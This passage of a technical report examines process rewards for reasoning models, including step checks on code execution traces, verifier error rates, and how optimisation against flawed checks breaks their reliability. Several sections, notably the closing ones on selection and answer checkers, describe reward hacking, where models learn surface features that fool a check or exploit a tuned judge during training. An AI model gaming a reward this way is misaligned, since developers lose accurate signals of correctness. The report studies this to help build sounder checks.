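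The model also practised the reverse task, finding an input that produces a given output. Tang and colleagues asked no questions about the steps for this task, because several inputs can give the same output. They ran the program on the proposed input and gave 2 points if it produced the given output and 0 otherwise.

Two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct were first trained to imitate worked examples. One was then rewarded only for final outputs and inputs, while the other was also rewarded for the steps.

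| Test | Final results only | With questions about steps |
|---|---|---|
| Output, CRUXEval | 83.5 | 85.6 |
| Output, LiveCodeBench | 81.0 | 82.3 |
| Output, REval | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| Input, CRUXEval | 84.3 | 81.0 |
| Whether a line runs, REval | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| A variable's state, REval | 67.2 | 74.5 |
| The next line to run, REval | 51.4 | 73.0 |
| Average | 76.3 | 80.8 |

The average rose by 4.5 points. More than two-thirds of that gain came from predicting the next line, and about three-quarters of the rest came from predicting the state of variables, which are the two tasks the training questions covered. Scores on final outputs rose by 0.9 to 2.1 points, and scores on inputs fell by 3.3. So the model learned what the reward measured, but this helped its final answers only a little.

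Some of the benefit carried over to writing code. Tang and colleagues gave both models the same further training, with rewards for passing unit tests. The model that had practised on steps then averaged 57.1 on nine coding measures, compared with 54.9 for the other.

*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the checks inside the trace. GPT-4o adds print statements to the program after important assignments and before the function returns, but never inside a loop, where they could produce hundreds of lines. The model then works through the program in order, and for each print statement it writes some reasoning followed by the exact text it expects to be printed. A rule compares this prediction with the interpreter's output and gives credit only for an exact match. Together, these predictions are worth 1 point, the same as the final answer.

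Because each value has a labelled place in the trace, the method can give credit to individual steps. For each checkpoint it compares the trace with others in the group, as GRPO does for whole traces, and adds a bonus proportional to

$$r_i\left(1+\frac{1}{n-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{n} r_j\right)$$

where *rᵢ* is 1 if the prediction at checkpoint *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *n* is the number of checkpoints. The average is zero for the last one. Suppose a trace has six checkpoints and gets only the first three right. The first earns 1 + 2/5 = 1.4, the third earns 1, and the wrong ones earn nothing. In a trace with no errors, the first earns 2. A correct early step is therefore worth more when correct steps follow it.

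Wang and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. In their ablation, they report 88.0% on CRUXEval output prediction for a baseline rewarded only for final answers and 91.6% for the full method. Elsewhere they report 84.5% for what seems to be the same baseline, so the gain is either 3.6 or 7.1 points. The predictions at checkpoints improved much more, from 66.3% correct to 80.7%.

The high score depends on having checkpoints during the test as well. On the original programs, without print statements, the model averaged 84.8% on CRUXEval and 77.0% on LiveCodeBench. CodeReasoner, an earlier model of the same size that learned from final outputs alone, got 86.0% and 77.7%. Adding the checkpoints raised the new model's scores to 91.1% and 86.5%. The arithmetic equivalent would be a worksheet with a labelled blank for each intermediate result. Giving the model one may be a good way to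 get correct answers, but it is different from teaching the model to lay out the work itself.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models could judge if predicted values were right. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was correct 64.8% of the time and GPT-4o 72.6%. They list their own rule at 100%, which is true by construction because the interpreter defines the right answer. This is a good reason to run the program when there is one. These results don't give an error rate for Zhang and colleagues' judge, which could read the recorded values and only had to match them to the trace. The rule also doesn't check the reasoning between the printed values, which can be wrong even when the values are right.

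### Credit for an inconsistent chain

One trace that Wang and colleagues print shows a problem with adding up step rewards. The program changes several strings and joins them, with six checkpoints. The model gets the first three right and the last three wrong, including the joined string that the function returns, but then gives the correct string as its final answer. The trace scores 1.48 out of 2, although the answer contradicts the work above it.

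Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, object to rewards that allow this. In their view the steps of an execution depend on each other, so a reward should measure whether the chain holds together. They also criticise the questions in ExecVerify for not giving credit to particular steps of the reasoning. In their own system, CodeThinker, the model divides a program into blocks and reports the variables after each one. Its process score is

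$$P=2\,\frac{\sum_t w_t\prod_{j\le t}\delta_j}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where *δⱼ* is 1 if block *j* and its reported variables match the real execution and 0 otherwise, and *wₜ* gives more weight to blocks with more branches. One error makes the product zero from that block onward, so later blocks earn nothing even if their values are right. The total reward adds up to 2 more points for the right answer, but only when *P* is at its maximum. With equal weights, the trace with three wrong checkpoints would get 1 point out of 4.

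The results modestly support the objection. On three tests of output prediction, again with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the complete reward averaged 81.48%. Letting later blocks earn credit after an error lowered this to 81.26%, and removing the process score lowered it to 80.56%. Checking the steps therefore added about 0.9 points, and requiring consistency added only 0.2. Using the process score to pick which unfinished traces to continue when collecting training examples added another 1.1 points.

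The mechanism that Qin and colleagues propose probably does not "completely resolve" reward hacking, as they say it can. They measure consistency as the share of blocks that a trace completes before its first error, and training raised this from 14.6% to 55.1%. A trace with no errors scores 100%, so at most 55.1% of the traces were free of errors, while 82.6% of the answers were right. If both figures cover the same tests, at least 27% of the questions got a right answer from a trace with a recorded error. Some of these recorded errors may come from dividing the program into different blocks, but probably not all of them.

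The rule would also penalise some correct solutions to word problems. A program runs in only one way on a given input, but the bakery problem has another correct route, through 35 and 48 bags. That route fails at the first step when checked against the values 96, 26 and 13, so it gets none of the process score, while the wrong plan that starts with 96 and then adds 70 gets a third of it. Before using such a reward in arithmetic, a developer would need values for every reasonable route or a way to recognise equivalent routes.

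Comparisons between these systems are uncertain. When Qin and colleagues retrained the earlier methods themselves, ExecVerify averaged 77.4% and CodeReasoner, which has no reward for steps, averaged 79.2%. This conflicts with Tang and colleagues' finding that questions about steps help. But ExecVerify scored 71.9% on CRUXEval outputs in this comparison and 85.6% in the original one, with the same starting model. Differences in training data and settings evidently change the scores by far more than the point or two that separates the rewards.

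Qin and colleagues also tested their model on mathematics, which it had not been trained on, and its average score over five tests rose by 5.3 points. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024, where the score rose by ten points (three problems out of 30), and MATH, where it rose by 12.6. The score rose by less than three points on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, which suggests that part of the gain on MATH came from how the model presented its answers. All these gains are measured against the model before any training, so they don't isolate the effect of checking intermediate values.

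### Steps that can be checked without a reference

If the model writes its steps as code, a computer can run them without a worked solution to compare against. In Countdown, for example, running an attempt shows whether it follows the rules and reaches the target. Word problems are harder to check because code can run without errors and still answer a different question from the one asked.

Formal proof goes further than running code because it could cover steps that have no number to compare. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only when each inference follows from its rules. To check a trace with it, a developer has a language model translate each step into a formal statement, and another program or model then looks for a proof. For instance, Lean could confirm that 3(*x* − 4) = 2*x* + 5 implies *x* = 17, however the algebra in between is written.

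In practice the translation is hard to trust. If the model turns a wrong step into a slightly different true statement, the proof succeeds and the error goes undetected. The check rejects a correct step if the proof search runs out of time. Informal solutions also skip small facts that a formal proof needs, such as *x* being nonzero when a step divides both sides by *x*. Even a perfect translation of the steps wouldn't catch the wrong plan for the bakery problem, because 96 + 70 = 166 is a theorem. The check would have to translate the question too, because the plan doesn't match it. Searching for a proof of every step in every trace also takes far more compute than comparing two numbers.

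### Chains with a missing link

Value checks would face a harder test on problems that may have no answer. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) worded chains of linear equations as statements about the prices of dishes. For example, if soup costs 3 dollars and two salads and a soup cost 17, a salad costs 7. The next statement then relates the salad to another dish. Other statements lead to dishes that don't affect the answer. In half of the problems, they removed a link that the solution needs, so the right answer is "Unknown". A second set of problems used logical rules instead of equations.

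Before any training on the task, the accuracy of Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters fell almost to zero on answerable price problems when the chain was longer than six steps. GRPO with an outcome reward didn't fix this, because it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

Checking intermediate values should help most in this situation, because a model that finds the first three prices and then makes a mistake should score above one that fails immediately. However, several features of the task could make a value check less effective than it was on code.

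One problem is that the models start out weak. If a model almost never finds even the first price, matching intermediate values separates its attempts no better than checking the final answer. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by choosing problems that their model could sometimes solve, and the three code studies began with imitation training on worked traces. Imitation training might not be enough for the price problems, since Liu and colleagues found that GRPO with an outcome reward still struggled after it.

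The format of the steps may matter too. Wang and colleagues had a labelled place for each value, so it was always clear which variable a number belonged to. Prices in ordinary sentences are harder to match to the right dish. A program that looks for a 7 can find it in the price of the wrong dish, and such false matches are common with small whole numbers.

Another difficulty is that a person can work through a set of price statements in many orders, while a program's execution has only one. The reference solutions that Liu and colleagues generated explore every branch and leave the path to the answer until last. A reward that followed them closely would give credit for working out irrelevant prices and penalize a short solution that went directly to the answer.

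The unanswerable problems may be the greatest difficulty. Suppose a chain has five links and the last is missing. In one trace, the model finds the first four prices and answers "Unknown", while in another it finds the same four and invents the fifth. A value check gives both traces the same credit because their first four prices are the same. The model has to learn when to stop, and checking intermediate prices doesn't measure that. The code tasks and the rewritten competition problems don't test this because they all have answers.

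Liu and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, adds one correct reference solution to every group of the model's attempts. With three failed attempts and an outcome reward of 0 or 1, the correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so the model can learn even from problems it can't solve. They report that this prevented the early collapse in training and significantly improved performance. Training on easier problems first also worked well, but only when they calibrated the difficulty carefully. Combining it with ANCHOR gave further gains.

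## How is the reliability of a check measured, and how much error can training bear?

Two rates describe a check's reliability. The false-positive rate, *a*, is the share of wrong traces it accepts, and the false-negative rate, *b*, is the share of right traces it rejects. A developer can measure both by running the check on a fixed set of traces that people have marked as right or wrong. Marking is slow, but checks that compare a value with a reference can be measured faster.

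### Which answers a checker gets wrong

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrites correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by putting a full stop after ½. A checker that rejects such a rewrite has produced a false negative. A checker that accepts a rewrite that changes the meaning, such as adding 1 to the answer, has produced a false positive. Nobody has to judge either case. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers, two of which are settings of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify. All four compare final answers, but a value check on intermediate results has to make the same comparison.

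| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison, descended from *DeepSeekMath* | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50%) |
| Cascade: string, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, reading the typesetting language LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

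About half of the rewrites change only spaces and punctuation, which inflates their share of the failures. Even so, the LaTeX setting rejected 37% of those rewrites but only about 3% of the others. The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them because its parser failed.

The percentages are less comparable than Xin suggests because each checker is scored only on the forms of answer it is said to handle, so the inputs differ. On answers from existing datasets alone, the range narrows to 57.5%–88.3%, and the top two checkers swap places.

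The cascade also accepts some wrong numbers. When Xin added or subtracted 1, it accepted none of the results if the correct answer was below 10,000 and all of them from there up. It counts a number *x* as equal to the reference *g* if

$$|x-g|\le 10^{-4}\,|g|$$

For an error of 1, this holds exactly when *g* is at least 10,000. The permitted error grows with the number, so the rule would accept an answer that is off by 100 in a problem about millions. The cascade's overall false-positive rate on this test was 16.0%, which is the share of test answers at or above 10,000 (206 out of 1,287), so a test set with only smaller answers would have given zero. Comparing whole numbers exactly and allowing a tolerance only for decimals would remove the problem.

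*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly fail by rejecting right ones, while model judges lean towards accepting. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained as verifiers and general models with human labels on 3,989 science and mathematics responses. The trained verifiers were accurate but missed right answers, and the general models had a higher risk of accepting wrong ones.

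### What acceptance is worth

Even accurate measurements of *a* and *b* don't tell a developer how far to trust an accepted trace. That also depends on the base rate, *p*, the share of traces that are right to begin with:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}$$

Suppose a check accepts 90% of right traces and 10% of wrong ones. If 20% of 1,000 traces are right, it accepts 180 of the 200 right traces and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 69% of accepted traces are right. If only 2% are right, it accepts 18 right traces and 98 wrong ones, and the figure falls to about 16%. On a benchmark like VerifyBench, where 45% of responses are right, 88% of the responses it accepts would be right. A good result there is therefore weak evidence of how the check will perform on the hard problems where developers most want a process reward.

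Even a small rate of false accepts can have a large effect on GRPO. Suppose the model never solves a problem, so all eight traces in a group are wrong. A perfect outcome reward gives eight zeros and no update. If the check accepts each trace with probability 0.1, it accepts at least one in 57% of groups. When it accepts exactly one, that trace has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, so the update is due entirely to the check's mistake.

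Published error rates often use a different denominator from *a* or *b*. One audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that 38.5% of the responses a rule had rejected were right. Other papers quote about 38% as a false-negative rate, but that figure is a share of rejected responses, whereas *b* is a share of right ones. If the rule never accepted a wrong answer, 38.5% would correspond to a *b* of 16% if 80% of all responses were right, and 63% if 50% were.

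### Random errors

Some errors are harmless on average. Let *r* be 1 for a right trace and 0 for a wrong one, and let *R* be the reward that the check gives. A right trace earns 1 with probability 1 − *b*, and a wrong trace earns 1 with probability *a*. If these probabilities depend on nothing else in the text, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid r]=(1-b)\,r+a\,(1-r)=a+(1-a-b)\,r$$

If a check gives a reward of 1 to each trace it accepts and 0 to the rest, wrongly accepting a fraction *a* of wrong traces and wrongly rejecting a fraction *b* of right ones, then wrong traces earn *a* on average and right traces earn 1 − *b*. Subtracting the group mean removes the *a* common to both, leaving a gap of 1 − *a* − *b* between them. Right traces therefore have the higher expected reward as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. At exactly 1 the check carries no information, and above 1 wrong traces earn more. When *a*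 and *b* are both 0.1, the gap is 0.8, four-fifths of what an error-free check would give.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and errors change that too. In a large group, the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong traces shrinks to the following fraction of its error-free size:

$$(1-a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}},\qquad q=a+(1-a-b)\,p$$

Here *q* is the share of traces that the check accepts. With both error rates at 0.1, the fraction is 0.73 when 20% of traces are right and 0.35 when 2% are. Random errors therefore do more harm on hard problems, where fewer traces are right.

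*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether learning from such rewards fails beyond some threshold. Gupta and Joshi summarise theory that puts the threshold at *a* + *b* = 1, and report code-generation experiments that agree. In those experiments, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same *a* + *b*. When *a* + *b* was 0.7, the model scored 14.6 if most errors were false positives and 16.0 if most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The formula above predicts this difference when few traces are right, because false positives then add more spread to the rewards.

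Models differ in how much error they tolerate. In another study from the survey, researchers reversed every reward on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although 1 − *a* − *b* was still 0.4. A training run can therefore fail even when it comfortably meets the theory's condition for learning in the right direction.

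The effect of errors also depends on which rewards they fall on. In a third study, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by at most 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. One likely reason is that a group of eight wrong traces still has equal rewards after all eight are reversed, so GRPO learns nothing from it. Reversing only one of them makes the rewards unequal, which gives GRPO a false difference to learn from.

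### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows *a* and *b*, it seems natural to undo their effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways of doing so. The "backward" correction replaces the reward with

$$\hat R=\frac{R-a}{1-a-b}$$

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, an accepted trace receives a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one receives −0.14. A right trace then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, as they would with a perfect check. But when *a* + *b* is close to 1, the small denominator magnifies every error.

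The "forward" correction needs only *b*. It multiplies a trace's contribution to the update by *b* if the check accepts the trace and by *b* − 1 if the check rejects it. Here those weights are 0.2 and −0.8. They average to zero for right traces and to −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average the model learns by moving away from wrong traces.

To estimate *b* during training, Cai and colleagues send a random tenth of the traces that a rule-based checker rejects to TinyV, a small model judge. They count the traces TinyV accepts as false negatives and scale that count up to all the rejected traces. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

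| Model | Untrained | Rule | Model judge | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The corrected runs beat the plain rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals alone made three of the four models worse, perhaps because TinyV was overturning many correct rejections. In the corrected run of the smallest model, 9.3% of traces went to appeal, so the rule must have rejected about 93% of traces, and TinyV overturned the rejection in 27% of the appeals. Taken at face value, these figures put *b* at nearly 0.8, which is hard to believe for a rule that can read ordinary numbers.

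The noise model doesn't explain why the correction helps. Under its assumptions, uncorrected rewards already produce updates in the right direction on average, only smaller ones. Both corrections only shift or rescale the rewards, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel them, as it cancelled the shrinking of the line-count bonus. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out the group normalisation in the corrected runs. When the check rejects all eight traces in a group, the forward weights then make all of them less likely, whereas ordinary GRPO would make no update from that group. Part of the gain may come from this change. Consistent with that, setting *b* anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 made little difference to the forward correction in a separate test with artificial errors.

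An appendix to the same paper shows why the denominator matters. On 500 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model judge accepted 168 wrong ones and rejected 81 right ones. The rate *a* is 168 divided by the number of wrong answers, and *b* is 81 divided by the number of right ones. However the 500 answers divide between right and wrong, the two rates add up to at least 0.96, so this judge could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues give the counts as 33.6% and 16.2% of all the answers, and Gupta and Joshi repeat the percentages without saying that they are shares of all the answers. Using those percentages as *a* and *b* would wrongly imply that half of the signal remains.

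### Errors that depend on the text

All of this assumes that the check's errors are random among equally correct traces. A check that relies on surface features makes systematic errors. If it accepts a wrong trace because the trace has three lines, it will accept other wrong three-line traces too, and the model can learn to write traces of that length.

The formula from the start of the report for the best model under a KL penalty shows how much it matters whether a check's errors are random or fixed by the text. Take the check with both error rates at 0.1 again, on problems where 2% of traces are right. If its errors are random each time, a right trace earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. As the penalty weakens, the best model moves towards producing only right traces. If the text alone decides which traces pass, every accepted trace earns 1, right or wrong. As the penalty weakens,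 the best model then moves towards producing the accepted traces in their original proportions, with about 16% of them right. The false-positive rate rises from 10% before training towards 100%, because the only wrong traces left are ones that the check accepts.

Actual training could be better or worse than this. The feature that fools the check may well be easier to learn than right reasoning, because it may be the same on every problem, while right reasoning differs from one problem to the next. Cai and colleagues express the general point as a covariance. When a check's verdicts on equally right traces vary with the wording, the update gains an extra term that favours the wording the check scores higher.

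They also tested errors that depend on format, with a false-negative rate of 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Training without correction lowered the model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This test was mild because the false-positive rate was 20% for every format, so no format made a wrong answer more likely to pass. False negatives of this sort may even be tolerable, since a checker that rejects answers ending in a full stop mostly trains a model to leave out the full stop.

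Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward rises while correctness falls. They show that the observations available during training are generally not enough to detect accepted errors, because a wrong trace that passes gets the same reward as a right one. Their remedy is to audit some of the traces for correctness, separately from the check. The correction based on these audits makes accepted errors less likely and right responses more likely, provided it outweighs the effect of the check's own reward.

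Error rates can also change even if the model doesn't exploit the check. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a verifier with no reference answer rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of right responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. If a developer measures a check only once, on the starting model's traces, the figures may no longer apply after a few hundred updates.

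### Testing a check on labelled steps

Measuring the reliability of a check on intermediate work requires labels for steps as well as answers. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 58% of the steps were marked correct. A step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake counts as wrong, although a check that only recomputes its arithmetic would pass it.

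They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. Doubling it and subtracting one gives 1 − *a* − *b*. The table applies this conversion to five of the 29 verifiers. The last two listed are trained reward models.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy on steps | 1 − *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 0.56 |
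| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8% | 0.12 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 38.5% | −0.23 |

If used as a reward on these steps, Skywork-PRM-7B would on average reward wrong steps more than right ones. The weaker prompted models fail because they accept almost every step. GPT-4.1's two published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of right steps and rejected only 14% of wrong ones. Its overall accuracy would still be about 63%, because most steps are right.

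A verifier's results on easier problems don't carry over to harder ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, which is older and has many easier problems, but 37.3 on this benchmark. A verifier that fails on olympiad proofs could still be adequate for grade-school arithmetic. The safest test set is a sample of traces from the model the developer is about to train.

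Letting gpt-oss-20B reason for longer raised its balanced F1, a stricter combination of the same two shares, from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments made almost no difference. Voting cancels independent mistakes, but a model that misreads a step once will probably misread it again. Different models also share mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judge models amounted to about two independent votes.

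### Testing a check by editing traces

A developer without labelled steps can test a check by editing traces in ways that shouldn't change their scores. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) rewords steps or makes them longer or shorter, so that "Compute the sum of the first three terms" becomes "Add the initial three numbers together". One of its printed examples divides both sides of 8*x* = 12 by 4 and concludes that *x* = 3, when the answer is 1.5. The example still works as a test because the reworded step makes the same mistake and should get the same low score. *EST-PRM* (2026) adds redundant steps that restate or verify earlier ones. It tested reward models on 4,687 chains of reasoning and found that their main weaknesses differed, so a developer can't assume that one kind of edit will expose every model's weaknesses.

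Reordering lines that don't depend on each other is another such edit. In the second correct route to the bakery answer, 70 ÷ 2 = 35 and 96 ÷ 2 = 48 can come in either order. A check that compares steps with a reference in sequence may fail this test.

Other edits should lower the score. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) corrupts GSM8K traces by flipping the sign of an operation, shifting a number slightly, or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. The paper uses these edits to train a reward model, but they work equally well as tests. The table shows how the four checks used earlier score the correct bakery trace after similar edits.

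| Edit | Should the score fall? | Count | Recomputation | Provenance | Reference match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | 3/3 | 6/6 | 3/3 |
| Add a verifying line, 96 ÷ 8 = 12 | No | 2 | 4/4 | 8/8 | 3/3 |
| Corrupt one number: 96 − 70 = 27 | Yes | 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 3/3 |
| Flip one sign: 96 + 70 = 26 | Yes | 2 | 2/3 | 6/6 | 3/3 |
| Change the final answer to 26 | Yes | 2 | 3/3 | 6/6 | 3/3 |
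| Change the question to 14 trays | Yes | 2 | 3/3 | 5/6 | 0/3 |

The count never changes. The reference match misses the corrupted number because 26 still appears on the next line, a weakness that is hard to spot by reading the rule. None of the four checks detects the changed final answer, so a developer would also need an answer check.

The last row tests whether a check depends on the question at all. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) ran a more drastic version of this test on trained reward models by shuffling or removing the question. Their scores changed little when the question was missing but significantly when steps were. A check that scores a trace the same with or without the question can't detect a plan that answers a different question.

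A random edit used to test a check can leave a line true, as when 2 + 2 becomes 2 × 2, so the developer has to confirm that each edit makes its line false. Artificial errors may also differ from those that models make, which is why Pandit and colleagues used only natural errors. A check must at least pass tests with edited lines, but its error rates have to be measured on real traces.

### How many traces to test

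Suppose a check accepts none of *n* wrong traces. Its false-positive rate could still be above zero, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only one time in twenty:

$$(1-a)^n=0.05,\qquad a\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a check accepts none of 300 wrong traces, the upper bound on its false positive rate *a* is about 1%. Whether that is low enough depends on the share of traces that are right. If *a* equals 1% and the check accepts 90% of right traces, then 65% of accepted traces are right when 2% of all traces are right. That figure falls to 15% when only 0.2% of all traces are right. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong traces with no false positives.

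The calculation assumes that the traces are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight traces from the same question, though part of it may reflect the question's difficulty. The usual correction for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.7, so 300 traces in groups of eight count as about 64 independent ones. The bound then rises to nearly 5%. Taking one wrong trace from each of 300 questions avoids this loss.

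The sample should also include cases where the rule is likely to break. A random sample of 300 wrong answers to grade-school problems might contain few numbers above 10,000, so Xin's cascade could pass with no false positives. Even a well-chosen sample gives a bound on the error rate only for traces like those in it, and training changes which traces the model writes.

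## What happens when a model is optimised against a flawed check?

A check can look accurate before training because the feature it rewards, such as writing several lines, usually accompanies a right answer. Optimisation makes high-scoring traces more likely, including those that have the feature but a wrong answer. Such traces may be too rare before training for a test to find them.

### How selection breaks a correlation

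Suppose a check scores each trace by its number of lines, with no upper limit. Half of a model's traces are long, and 80% of those are right. Nearly all the others are short, and 20% of those are right. One trace in a thousand is filler, which is longer than anything else and never right. On ordinary traces the line count is a good guide to correctness, and a sample of 300 traces would contain no filler about 74% of the time.

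Now let a program draw several traces for each problem and keep the longest:

| Traces drawn | Chance that the longest is filler | Chance that the longest is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 76% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 79% |
| 100 | 10% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 29% |

Selection helps when it is mild but does harm when it is strong, even though the check and the model stay the same. Training with a KL penalty has a similar effect. If filler scores one point more than a long trace, its odds relative to long traces are multiplied by e^(1/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. Filler starts out 500 times rarer, so it becomes more common than long traces in the model that maximises the penalised reward once β is below about 0.16. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of failure as a consequence of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops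 being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Capping the count at three lines, as the best reward in the GSM8K search did, stops traces padded with filler from outscoring other long traces. But the model can still earn the maximum by writing out steps it used to skip, which may improve its answers, or by splitting one line into three, which won't. The original correlation can't be used to predict which will happen, because it doesn't show whether the extra lines caused the right answers.

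### Step scorers that respond to style

Reward models trained to score each step can fail under selection too. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) used them to guide a beam search, in which a language model proposes several next steps and the search keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores. In one example, a step required a number to be at least 5 and at most −5. The reward model gave this impossible step a score of 0.973, and the search ended with a wrong answer. The language model was not trained on these scores, so selection alone was enough to cause the failure.

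Song and colleagues blame the labels from which the scorer learned. Let *X* be a reasoning path, *Y* its label, and *Z* a feature unrelated to correctness, such as length or a stock phrase, which is either present (1) or absent (0). A scorer that predicts the label learns

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]=\sum_{z}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,Z=z]\,P(Z=z\mid X)$$

If the labels are nearly always good when the feature is present and bad when it is absent, the right side reduces to *P*(*Z* = 1 | *X*). The scorer has then learned to detect the feature instead of judging the mathematics. Real labels presumably contain more information than this, but a partial bias would push scores in the same direction.

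To find such features, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break another network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that behaved differently in wrong steps with high scores than in all other steps. They then replaced each step's score with the average score over the values those features usually take. Across two scorers and three language models, this raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K.

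These gains suggest that something other than correctness was inflating the scores, though it may not have been style. The comparison group included right steps and wrong steps with low scores, so a selected feature could mark a type of mathematics on which the scorer is inaccurate. Comparing wrong steps with right steps that scored equally high would be a better test. The correction also lowered the scores of the targeted steps by only about 0.04 on average.

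### Answer checkers that fail during training

In training, the model can also change what it writes in response to the check. The most detailed evidence in mathematics concerns checks on final answers and comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (first released as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*). They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four training datasets and used GPT-4o to label them as right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two people.

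Three rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected some right ones written in unusual forms. For example, one rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. Huang and colleagues report that 14% of right answers were rejected on average, which matches the average for the simplest checker, one that mostly compares strings. Their detailed results put the other two at 7% to 8%. On the hardest dataset, the three rejected between 12% and 22% of right answers.

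The problem grows as the model being trained gets stronger. Math-Verify, one of the three, rejected about 8% of correct answers from the strongest reasoning models, and a considerably smaller share from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models can solve some complex questions whose answers the rules grade incorrectly. A strong model may therefore get no reward for solving them. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise finds that a strong model judge matters more when the training answers are harder to verify.

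Huang and colleagues then built hybrid checkers, in which a model judge rechecks answers that Math-Verify rejects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset. The table compares each checker's accuracy on fixed data with the score of the model trained with it. Each score is an average over six tests at the best point in the run.

| Checker | Accepted answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Score after training | Hacking |
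|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 | No |
| Rules and an untuned 1.5B judge | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 | No |
| Rules and the same judge, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 | Yes |
| Rules and general-verifier (1.5B) | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 | No |

The tuned and untuned judges look almost identical on fixed data. When Huang and colleagues tested them only on answers that the rules had rejected, the tuned judge was clearly better, accepting 62% of the correct ones compared with 49% for the untuned judge, but the tuned judge was the one that failed in training.

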